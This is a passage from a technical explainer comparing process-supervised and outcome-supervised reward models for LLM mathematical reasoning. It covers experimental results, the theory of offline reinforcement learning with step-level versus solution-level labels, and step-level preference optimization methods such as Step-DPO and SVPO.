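Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used models based on GPT-4 to generate and score 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Best-of-N with the PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew as N increased.

The PRM led at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, Lightman and colleagues saw the ORM's accuracy fall slightly as N grew, while the PRM's did not. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is a wrong solution that the ORM overrates.

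The team also tried recent science and mathematics exams, released after they had compiled the pretraining data, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
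| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234. The PRM did best on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC, a mathematics competition. This is decent evidence that the PRM's advantage carries over to new questions and related subjects, though each exam has few questions.

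### Separating the labels from the data

These results don't show that the step labels made the difference, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. Active learning had filled the PRM's training set with wrong answers. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set that was more than ten times as large and didn't overlap with the PRM's. Lightman and colleagues thought PRM800K alone would be a poor training set for an ORM because so few of its solutions are right. Mixing its solutions with random ones didn't help.

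Grading against an answer key adds another complication, because solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are marked correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) could do badly because of these false labels, even if one label per solution would otherwise be enough.

To separate these factors, the team used the same small-scale setup as for active learning, with the large PRM in place of human labellers. The small models had about 200 times less pretraining compute. A small policy wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and each set of solutions received three kinds of label:

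- **Step labels from the large PRM**, stopping at the first error.
- **One label per solution from the large PRM**, positive only if every step passes.
- **One label per solution from the answer key.**

All three cases use the same solutions, so the choice of data can't explain any difference in results. Both kinds of label from the large PRM are based on the same judgements, but only the step labels show where the error is. The two kinds of whole-solution label differ mainly on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

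When reward models chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. The large PRM's whole-solution labels also produced a noticeably better reward model than the answer key's labels. So the ORM's weakness comes partly from lucky solutions, but more from labels that don't show where the error is. An answer key, not the large PRM, graded the chosen solutions, so the test was fair in that respect.

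However, the experiment measures the value of labels per solution, not per dollar. Labeling another million solutions with an answer key costs almost nothing. The large PRM is also probably more consistent than a group of people, so real human labels might have a smaller advantage.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, repeated the comparison with the actual human labels. They trained a PRM and an ORM from the same starting models on PRM800K, labelling a solution positive for the ORM only if people had found no error in it. The PRM was better at choosing among 16 solutions on both GSM8K and MATH. This is useful support, but their ORM had the skewed training set that Lightman and colleagues had avoided. With a 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, the ORM did worse than majority voting, so it may have been an unfairly weak baseline.

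### Do the two papers conflict?

Lightman and colleagues say that their results don't conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, and attribute the difference to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision gave similar results, and process supervision did better as the number of step-labelled solutions grew.

The dataset sizes fit this account. Uesato and colleagues had about 683,000 solutions with outcome labels and 1,560 with step labels, a ratio of roughly 440 to 1. At OpenAI the ratio was about 16 to 1, assuming the ORM's data covered the same 12,000 problems as PRM800K.

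But neither paper demonstrates this explanation. The trend comes from small models on MATH with labels from another model, while the result to be explained comes from a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with human labels. A direct test, which neither team ran, would collect more human step labels on GSM8K and check whether the PRM starts to outperform the ORM.

Another plausible explanation is that step labels have less to add on GSM8K, however many are collected, because answer keys may give an ORM misleading labels less often there. The ProcessBench labels showed that right answers with flawed reasoning are much rarer on GSM8K than on MATH. The PRM's advantage on GSM8K in the experiment by Lee and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation, subject to the doubt about their ORM. The two explanations could both be partly right.

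### Beating majority voting in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the more difficult comparison for PRMs has been with majority voting, which needs only the solutions themselves. A PRM has to outperform voting to be worth running. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports that voting over 64 solutions raised accuracy on MATH500 from 44.6% to 63.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 65.8% to 70.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

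Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested seven PRMs on solutions from five models. These are average accuracies for two of the PRMs on MATH problems, with 32 solutions per problem:

| PRM | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Weighted voting | Calibrated voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
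| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

Good labels evidently don't guarantee that a PRM will work with every policy. When Kuang and colleagues used a PRM trained on human labels for best-of-N, the results were 4.4 points worse than without the PRM. At OpenAI, a PRM trained on the same labels had beaten majority voting by 8.6 points. One difference is that OpenAI's PRM started from a much stronger model. It also scored solutions from the policy whose work people had labelled, while Kuang and colleagues applied theirs to other models' solutions.

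The table also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about weighted voting. Uesato and colleagues found it about 1 point better than best-of-N, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain. Voting reduces the effect of a PRM's mistakes, so it helps a lot when the PRM is weak and may slightly hurt when the PRM is strong.

Calibrated voting goes further by letting bad solutions count against their answer. Kuang and colleagues derive the best weight for a solution with score $s$ as

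$$w(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the chance that the policy answers the problem correctly and $m$ is the number of different answers it gives. The derivation assumes that solutions are independent and that all wrong answers are equally likely. With $q = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the second term is 1.39. If a score is ten times as common among wrong solutions as among right ones, the first term is −2.30 and the weight is −0.91.

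In ordinary weighted voting, every score is at least zero, so enough bad solutions can outvote a few good ones. In the greatest-common-factor example, eight solutions with the answer 320,000 and a score of 0.2 each would total 1.6 and beat the right answer's 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every score changes the totals to −2.4 for 320,000 and 0.5 for the right answer.

In practice, Kuang and colleagues fit a cut-off like the earlier 0.5 for each pair of policy and PRM, using up to 1,000 problems with known answers. The version in the table uses the log-odds of the score. Averaged over all 35 pairs, it was more accurate than ordinary weighted voting while using 37.1% as much computation on MATH and 21.3% as much on MATH500.

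Two of their policies were small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, majority voting reached 54.1%, while best-of-N reached 62.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B but only 45.0% with the PRM trained on PRM800K. A PRM can therefore greatly improve or worsen a reasoning model's results. The 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smaller one under majority voting, which suggests that something in the set-up, perhaps a length limit, lowered these models' scores and left more room for a PRM to help.

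Even the better PRMs sometimes pick a wrong solution when a right one is available. In Gadetsky and colleagues' best-of-8 test, at least one of the eight solutions was right for 69.1% of problems, but the best PRM chose a right one for only 60.8%. They also found that majority voting was harder to beat with larger policies. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that drawing more samples usually stops helping after several hundred solutions.

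All of these policies are small by late-2026 standards. We can't tell from these results how much a PRM would add to the strongest current models, which already check much of their own work.

### Outside mathematics

Lee and colleagues also ran the broadest test outside mathematics, using MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from law to engineering. They compared four reward models: an ORM and a PRM that output scores directly, and versions of both that write out a check of the solution before scoring it. All four were trained on the same questions and solutions, and solutions came from five policies.

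The direct PRM did no better than the direct ORM. The ORM that wrote out checks did best overall, and the PRM that wrote out checks did worst. In mathematics, the written-check ORM was also slightly ahead of the written-check PRM, even with human labels. An ORM that writes out its reasoning can look for mistakes step by step without step labels, which may be why the labels add so little.

The step labels may well explain the PRMs' poor results. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, made the step labels for MMLU-Pro, whereas the outcome labels came from an answer key. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, the direct PRM got much worse. The result therefore applies to model-generated step labels outside mathematics. Good human labels might do better, but nobody has collected them across 14 subjects.

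Length is their other explanation. If a PRM multiplies its step scores, errors in those scores accumulate. When the errors are independent and the logarithm of each score has error variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the product is at least

$$\sigma^2 T$$

for $T$ steps. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the typical error is 0.2 after 4 steps and 1.0 after 100, enough to multiply or divide the score by 2.7. Their full theorem also lets errors in nearby steps partly cancel.

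The theorem assumes, without proof, that an ORM's error doesn't grow with length, which weakens the contrast with ORMs. The experiments also used the minimum step score instead of the product. Across subjects, longer solutions were associated with smaller gains over majority voting for the written-check PRM (a correlation of −0.61), but length and gains were almost uncorrelated for the direct PRM (−0.06).

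PRMs also did badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench. Lee and colleagues treat these as cases where the model recovered from a mistake, so they count a low score as an error. But some of these solutions will have reached the right answer by luck, and process supervision is meant to score those low. Either way, a low score is unhelpful to someone who only wants the right answer, because it makes a correct solution less likely to be chosen.

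Other results are more favourable. Kuang and colleagues tested a PRM made for many subjects on 11 parts of MMLU-Pro, with 16 solutions per question. Majority voting averaged 54.6%, best-of-N 57.0% and calibrated voting 58.8%. Best-of-N gained most over majority voting in law, where it scored 45.3% against 35.8%, but it was a point behind in engineering. Each subject had only about 100 test questions. Deng and colleagues' rewriting method helped with code, instructions and logic as well as mathematics.

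Step scores seem least suited to ordinary writing. In *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained PRMs on sentence-by-sentence ratings of general answers. For writing and tasks with long documents, scoring by sentence was significantly less accurate than scoring the whole answer. They give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect", a true sentence whose first half is false by itself. Much of an essay or a conversation can't be judged right or wrong in isolation the way a line of algebra usually can.

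### The cost of checking

Lee and colleagues found that direct reward models, whether PRMs or ORMs, took about 0.0005 seconds per solution. With ten written checks per solution, the PRM took 0.0306 seconds and the ORM took 0.0571, roughly 60 and 115 times as long. The PRM was faster than the ORM because it stopped at the first error.

The time spent on written checks could instead go into writing more solutions. Suppose a solution takes 500 tokens and a written check takes 3,000. Checking 64 solutions once then takes 192,000 tokens, six times as many as writing them, and the same number of tokens would produce 384 more solutions to vote on. Written checks make most sense when adding solutions no longer improves the vote, or when there is no final answer to vote on.

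Scoring steps takes less compute if the verifier reuses what the policy has already computed. As a language model writes, it produces lists of numbers called hidden states, which carry some information about whether its answer is right. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) feeds the hidden states from the end of each step to a verifier with about 2 million parameters. In 15 of 16 combinations of policy and mathematics benchmark, this verifier matched or beat a 55-million-parameter one that reads the text.

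The verifier learns from final answers alone, so it needs no step labels. It was compared with a model far smaller than the 7-billion-parameter PRMs above, so the result doesn't show that hidden states can replace those PRMs. The verifier also needs the policy's hidden states, so outsiders can't use it with a model whose developer provides only the text.

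## What theory says about learning from fixed data with and without step labels

Choosing among solutions only requires scoring what a fixed policy writes. Training a better policy is harder because a better policy takes steps that are rare in the stored solutions, so there is little evidence for scoring them. Theorists ask how many stored solutions this training requires, and how much that number rises if each solution has one label instead of a label on every step. The increase they find ranges from a modest factor to an exponential one, depending on what they assume about the labels and the states.

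### Coverage

Coverage compares how often two policies take the same steps. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes step $a$ there, and let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the stored solutions. Step-level coverage is the largest ratio between the two policies at any step, and whole-solution coverage is the largest ratio for any complete solution $\tau$:

$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\mu(s,a)} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{whole}} = \max_{\tau}\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)}$$

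A large $C_{\text{step}}$ is bad. If it is 100, the new policy takes some step 100 times as often as the stored solutions do, so an error in scoring that step could matter a great deal even if it barely affected the fit.

In a toy problem with $H$ steps, each step offers two options, A and B, and the state records only how many steps are done. The policy behind the stored solutions picks each option with probability 1/2, and the new policy always picks A. At each step, the new policy is twice as likely to pick A as the old one, so step-level coverage is 2. The complete solution AA…A has probability 1 under the new policy but $(1/2)^H$ under the old one.

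| Steps | Step-level coverage | Whole-solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

When every step has a reward, only step-level coverage matters. Half of the stored solutions use A at step 7, and their rewards at that step show how good A is there, whatever happened at the other steps. When each solution has only a total reward, the natural worry is that a learner's fitted scores are reliable only for complete solutions like those in the data. The learner would then need about $2^H$ solutions.

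### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues prove that this worry is unfounded under certain conditions. They choose the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, by least squares:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^{(i)},a_h^{(i)}) - R^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

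$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Totals lie between 0 and 1.

This bound does not depend on whole-solution coverage. For a fixed accuracy, $n$ grows with $H^3 C_{\text{step}}$, which is 16,000 in the 20-step toy problem. An argument based on whole-solution coverage gives 1,048,576. Both figures leave out constants and the same accuracy and logarithmic terms, so they compare growth rates and don't estimate real sample sizes. Below 12 steps, the whole-solution argument gives the smaller number.

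To train a policy, Jia and colleagues split the stored solutions in half, fit step rewards on one half, and use them to fill in the missing rewards in the other. Any offline algorithm designed for step rewards can then train on the second half. The final policy falls short of the best one by at most the algorithm's error plus a term like the bound above.

The theorem is surprising because a model can fit the totals while scoring individual steps wrongly, if its errors cancel. In the two-step toy problem, for example, a fitted model could overrate A by 0.3 at step 1, underrate A by 0.3 at step 2, and score B correctly.

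| Solution | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| AB | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| BA | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors cancel in AA, but about half of the stored solutions are AB or BA, where they don't, so with enough data least squares will reject this model. To cancel in all four solutions, the errors at each step must be the same for A and B, such as +0.3 at step 1 and −0.3 at step 2. Errors like these don't change which policy looks best.

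The general proof relies on the Markov property, which means that once the current state is known, the path to it doesn't help predict what comes next. Suppose many stored solutions pass through the same state, but the errors before it add up to very different amounts. The errors after it can't cancel the difference, because the later steps don't depend on how the solution got there, so the totals would fit badly. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly constant at a well-visited state. States where it isn't must be rare in the stored solutions, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often. This risk adds up over the steps, so it grows polynomially with $H$, whereas whole-solution coverage multiplies the ratios across steps.

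### Comparisons between whole solutions

The same idea works when people only say which of two complete solutions is better. Jia and colleagues fit step rewards to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, and the error again depends on step-level coverage. The bound gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of the total reward. This factor is about 7 for $V=1$ and about 110,000 for $V=5$. It grows so fast because the size of a large reward gap is hard to estimate from comparisons. A solution that is 5 points better wins 99.3% of the time, and one that is 10 points better wins 99.995% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart.

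This result seems to contradict earlier work. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues prove that step-level coverage is not enough for learning from such comparisons, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats whole-solution coverage as essential on the basis of that proof.

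The explanation may lie in how the stored solutions were generated. Suppose the two-step data contained only AA and BB. Each option would appear half the time at each step, so step-level coverage would still be 2. But the faulty model in the table would fit these data perfectly and overrate AB. Jia and colleagues exclude such data by assuming that the stored solutions come from a policy whose choices depend only on the current state. If the state is only the step count, the second choice can't depend on the first.

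### Pessimism and the cost of longer solutions

The training method that Jia and colleagues describe needs data with good coverage of every policy that training might produce. Training searches for a policy that scores well under fixed, fitted rewards, and it may find one that scores well only because of an error in those rewards. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means preferring policies whose value the data support.

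For example, suppose one option averages 0.7 over 400 stored solutions and another averages 0.9 over four. A simple form of pessimism subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of solutions. The scores become 0.65 and 0.4, so the option with more data is chosen. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the best policy.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, build pessimism into a method called OPAC. It looks for step rewards and value estimates that fit the stored data well but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the stored behaviour. It then shifts the policy towards the steps that still look good, and repeats. With enough repetitions and suitable function classes, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

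$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi^\star)}{n}}\right)$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that in the worst case no method can get the error below the order of $H^2/\sqrt n$, even when step-level coverage is at most 2.

This $H^2$ isn't directly comparable with the earlier $H^{3/2}$ because the rewards are scaled differently. Jia and colleagues scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, whereas Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so the total can reach $H$. On that second scale, the earlier bound grows as $H^{5/2}$, so Ren and Xie's $H^2$ bound is better by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

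With one label per solution and constant coverage, a learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ solutions to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, where $H$ is the number of steps. For step rewards, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. They conclude that learning from single labels takes $H$ times as many solutions. With the same number of solutions, the error is $\sqrt H$ times as large. For 20-step problems, that means 20 times as many solutions or about 4.5 times the error.

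The amount of extra data needed depends heavily on how noisy the labels are. In the example behind the lower bound, one option at each step is slightly better than the other, and the label is either 0 or $H$, drawn at random so that its average equals the solution's true total. A 20-step solution worth 11 points gets a label of 20 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. This noise is much larger than the contribution of any single step. If the label were the exact total, about 21 solutions would usually be enough to work out every step's contribution by solving simultaneous equations. An answer key is also less noisy than this label, because it always gives the same solution the same mark.

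There are two more reasons not to take the factor of $H$ too literally. First, it compares the worst case for single labels with the worst case for step rewards, which occur on different problems. In Ren and Xie's example, exact step rewards would reveal the better options after a few solutions, so the gap there is much larger than $H$. Second, the hidden logarithmic factors include the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. In the example, that number grows exponentially with $H$, so its logarithm grows in proportion to $H$ and can't be ignored.

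### When every step has to succeed

Summing rewards over steps gives partial credit to a proof with a false step, even though one false step makes the proof invalid. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%. A policy trained to raise the sum may therefore learn to produce solutions that are only mostly correct.

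Ren and Xie study this case by replacing the sum with a product. Each step earns 1 or 0, and the solution earns

$$R = \prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h$$

They note that reward models for mathematics effectively use this rule when they require every step to be correct. With only $R$ as the label, learning can become hopeless. In the toy problem, suppose one option at each step is right, the learner doesn't know which, and the stored solutions again come from coin flips. For any learner with $n$ solutions, there is an arrangement of right options for which its expected success rate falls short of the best possible by at least

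$$\frac14\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right)$$

For $H=20$, one random solution in 1,048,576 succeeds. A set of 10,000 solutions has less than a 1% chance of containing a success, and without one, the data rule out only those particular combinations. Even with 262,144 solutions, the worst-case shortfall is at least 12.5 percentage points. Step-level coverage is good, at only 2, but that doesn't help here.

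Labels on every step remove the difficulty. When there are two options, marking one as wrong shows that the other is right. One fully labelled solution is therefore enough, or a few if labellers sometimes make mistakes.

Stopping at the first error, as OpenAI's labellers did for most of PRM800K, would lose this advantage in the toy problem, because each solution would reveal the right options only up to its first mistake. Learning all 20 would require a stored solution whose first 19 steps are right, and only one in 524,288 is. Collecting labels in rounds avoids this problem, because each new solution can begin with the options already known to be right. Each solution then reveals about two more on average, so around ten are enough.

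Ren and Xie measure how much a single label hides with the coefficient

$$\kappa = \sup_{r\neq r'} \frac{\sum_{h}\mathbb E_\mu\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ is large when two reward functions disagree about many steps but give nearly the same labels to whole solutions. In the 20-step problem, two reward functions that disagree at every step give different labels to only two of the 1,048,576 possible solutions, which makes $\kappa$ at least 10 million. Ren and Xie prove that, under some technical conditions, a polynomial number of solutions is enough if $\kappa$ and a second coefficient are small. For the product rule, the second coefficient stays small if every partial solution in the data has a reasonable chance of being completed without a mistake.

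Real policies do much better than coin flips. A policy that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time produces a fully correct solution about 12% of the time, so a learner has many correct solutions to learn from. The exponential data requirement becomes a concern when nearly every stored solution fails, as happens on the hard problems where Lightman and colleagues expected step labels to help most.

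### Learning from new solutions

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can sometimes escape these limits if it can try new solutions and get a label for each. The analysis uses coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, which measures the best step-level coverage that any dataset could provide for all the policies under consideration. When coverability is bounded and the reward is a sum over steps, the paper's method needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with one label each, which is within about a factor of $H$ of a standard method that uses step rewards.

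They also construct a two-step problem in which single labels are exponentially worse. The learner knows in advance how each step changes the state, but the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough, but with only total rewards, the number grows exponentially in $d$. The difficulty therefore comes from the complexity of the reward, so short solutions don't avoid it.

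Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration. An error in the model can keep the learner away from the solutions that would reveal the error, and in the worst case no number of attempts is enough. Their method instead estimates rewards and values together. The warning matters for frozen reward models, which never get new labels.

### When the state is all the text so far

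The toy problem has low step-level coverage because its state records only the step count, so many different solutions pass through the same state. A language model's state usually contains all the earlier text, so two solutions that differ in one early word share no states after that word. The state before the last step identifies nearly the whole solution, which makes step-level coverage equal to whole-solution coverage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for direct preference optimization applied word by word. With the full history as the state, even the toy problem has a step-level coverage of $2^H$.

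The equivalence between single labels and step rewards still holds, but it is much less useful. The standard guarantees for step rewards also depend on step-level coverage, so both sets of guarantees become exponentially weak in the worst case. Emadi argues that the equivalence theorem does not apply to reasoning chains because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with their length.

The severity of this problem depends on how far the new policy moves from the old one. Suppose training raises the chance of the right step from 90% to 99%. A fully correct solution becomes 1.1 times as likely for each step it contains, so whole-solution coverage is about 7 for 20 steps and about 14,000 for 100. Even by this measure, short solutions and modest improvements are manageable, but long chains of reasoning are not.

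A reward model may also generalise in ways that these coverage ratios don't measure. Someone who knows that $6 \times 2 = 12$ can check that line in a solution they have never seen, and so can a good PRM. One way to represent this is to merge states that mean the same thing, such as Emadi's example of "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5". If correctness and future steps depend only on the merged state, the coverage ratios may be small again. But the merged state must keep everything that affects the rest of the solution, including its assumptions, its plan and any mistakes so far. Nobody has shown that a state this complete would recur often enough in real mathematical text.

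Merging states brings another problem, which Emadi analyses. If later steps blur the difference between a good and a bad early step, the final outcome carries little information about the early one. Let $\Delta^2$ measure the difference just after step $t$, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of it that survives each later step. Using final outcomes alone, telling the good version from the bad one takes at least on the order of

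$$\frac{1}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

solutions. With $\eta=0.9$ and $\Delta^2=0.1$, a million outcomes can reach back about 110 steps. With $\eta=0.7$, they reach back about 32.

The formula gives only limited support for step labels. An arithmetic error often carries through to the answer, so $\eta$ is close to 1 and the signal barely fades. When the signal fades, the early step has little effect on whether the answer is right, so someone who only wants right answers has little reason to evaluate it. The result matters more to someone who wants every step to be sound. The formula also applies only to tests that use final outcomes, whereas a reward model takes the solution itself as input and can recognise similar mistakes across problems.

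### Are human step labels the true rewards?

In the equivalence theorem, the step labels are the true rewards, and the single label is their sum. Human labels on reasoning steps don't fit that description because labellers make mistakes, often stop at the first error and, under PRM800K's rules, could mark down a correct step that was hard to check.

Human step labels differ from true step rewards by more than noise, because the true rewards depend on the goal. If the goal is the right final answer, the true reward is 0 at every step except the last, which earns 1 if the answer is right. A record of true step rewards then contains the same information as an answer key, so the equivalence is trivial. Human step labels add evidence about whether a partial solution is on track, which makes them more like an advantage than a reward. The equivalence theorem doesn't address how much that evidence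 helps.

If the goal is sound reasoning, human step labels come closer to the true rewards, but matching the answer key is no longer a reliable outcome label because some flawed solutions reach the correct answer. A suitable single label would be positive only when every step is right. This is Ren and Xie's product rule, under which single labels can be exponentially worse than step labels.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any measured gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from limitations of current algorithms, not from a basic statistical disadvantage. Their theorem is weak support for that view in written mathematics, because it assumes additive rewards and gives a useful bound only when step-level coverage is small. The experiment closest to the product rule is the small-scale comparison by Lightman and colleagues, in which a large PRM supplied both kinds of label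 and step labels produced a better reward model than whole-solution labels.

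## Training the reasoning model on fixed step-labelled data

After people stop labelling, a developer can still use their labels to improve the policy. The methods differ mainly in how much new text the policy generates during training. In the strictest version it generates none, and training only shifts probability between steps already in the dataset.

### Preferring one next step to another

Direct preference optimization (DPO) normally compares complete answers. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, argue that this suits long solutions badly. A wrong solution usually starts well, and DPO lowers the probability of all of it, including the correct opening steps. Their alternative compares two versions of a single step. Let $x$ be the problem, $s_{<k}$ the correct steps so far, $s_k^+$ a correct next step and $s_k^-$ a wrong one. The loss for the pair is

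$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^+\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^+\mid x,s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^-\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^-\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of its starting point.

In a pair from the greatest-common-factor problem, the shared beginning is the goal and the plan, the wrong next line is $200{,}000 = 2^9 \cdot 5^4$, and the right one is $200{,}000 = 2^6 \cdot 5^5$. Suppose training has moved the log-ratios from 0 to +2 for the right line and −1 for the wrong one. After the shared beginning, the policy now writes the right line about 7.4 times as often as before, and the wrong line about 0.37 times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55. Lai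 and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.4 or 0.5, so the policy has to move less to reach a given loss.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.3, but the policy would then write the right line only 37% as often as it did at the start. This can happen because DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected text faster than it raises the probability of preferred text, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

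Lai and colleagues build their pairs in three stages:

1. The policy solves problems with known answers, and the team keeps the wrong solutions.
2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in each.
3. The policy starts again from just before that step and writes several continuations. The team keeps those that reach the right answer and takes the first new step of one as the preferred step.

A bad step can still lead to the right answer, so a person or GPT-4 may also need to check the preferred step.

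Using correct steps generated by the model itself means nobody has to write them, and it also seems to train the policy better. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.1%. With the model's own steps, it rose to 55.8%. The difference between the two results is only about 35 of 5,000 test problems, so this is modest evidence. Lai and colleagues explain that a policy gives very low probability to text that someone else wrote, and that this probability is hard to raise through training.

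If the explanation is right, it limits direct reuse of PRM800K. The dataset's rated alternatives for the same step would make natural preference pairs, but for any policy other than OpenAI's, a different model wrote them, as with GPT-4's corrections. One way around this is to train a PRM on the human labels and use it to score steps that the new policy generates.

### How much step-level pairs help

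Lai and colleagues compared their method with whole-solution DPO, using 5,000 pairs for each. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, made a similar comparison for their own method, SVPO. These are the results on MATH:

| Starting model | Source of step judgements | Before | Whole-solution DPO | Step-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
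| Qwen2-7B | People or GPT-4 | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | People or GPT-4 | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Tree search and an answer key | 56.9% | 57.1% | 59.5% |

Step-level training scored higher in every comparison, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. With about 10,000 pairs, Lai and colleagues improved the 72-billion-parameter model by 3.0 points over its starting point, but the smaller model by only 1.0. They suspect that larger models have more unused ability for the method to bring out.

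SVPO uses tree search to label step preferences without people or GPT-4. The policy grows a tree of partial solutions, with several possible next steps at each point. Each finished solution scores +1 if it matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't. The search passes these scores back up the tree and averages them at every step. Of two steps that share a parent, the one with the higher average is preferred. Like a rollout label, this average estimates the chance of success.

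SVPO also gives the policy a small value head that learns the tree's averages, and adds a loss term that keeps the policy's preference gaps close to the value head's. Removing that term lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 58.3%, a loss of half the gain over whole-solution DPO. The value head helped more at test time, when using it to guide a beam search raised accuracy from 59.5% to 67.2%, a much larger improvement than preference training had produced.

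Other papers change what the loss includes. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues object that training on the first wrong step ignores the other steps, so they use a PRM's scores for every step in the solution. According to *CPL* (2024), pairs built around first errors explore too few alternatives. The method adds estimates of each step's advantage to the loss, because some pairs differ far more in value than others.

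A theorem in *GPO* (2025) helps explain what all this can achieve. Suppose both candidate steps come from the starting policy and the preferences follow the advantage. Step-level DPO then has the same solution as imitating the starting policy's own steps, with each step weighted by

$$\exp\left(\frac{A(s_k)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $A(s_k)$ is the step's advantage. With $\beta = 0.4$, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.2 gets a weight of 1.65, and one that lowers it by 0.4 gets 0.37. A step that the starting policy never writes gets no weight at all, however good it is. This is the coverage problem in its simplest form.

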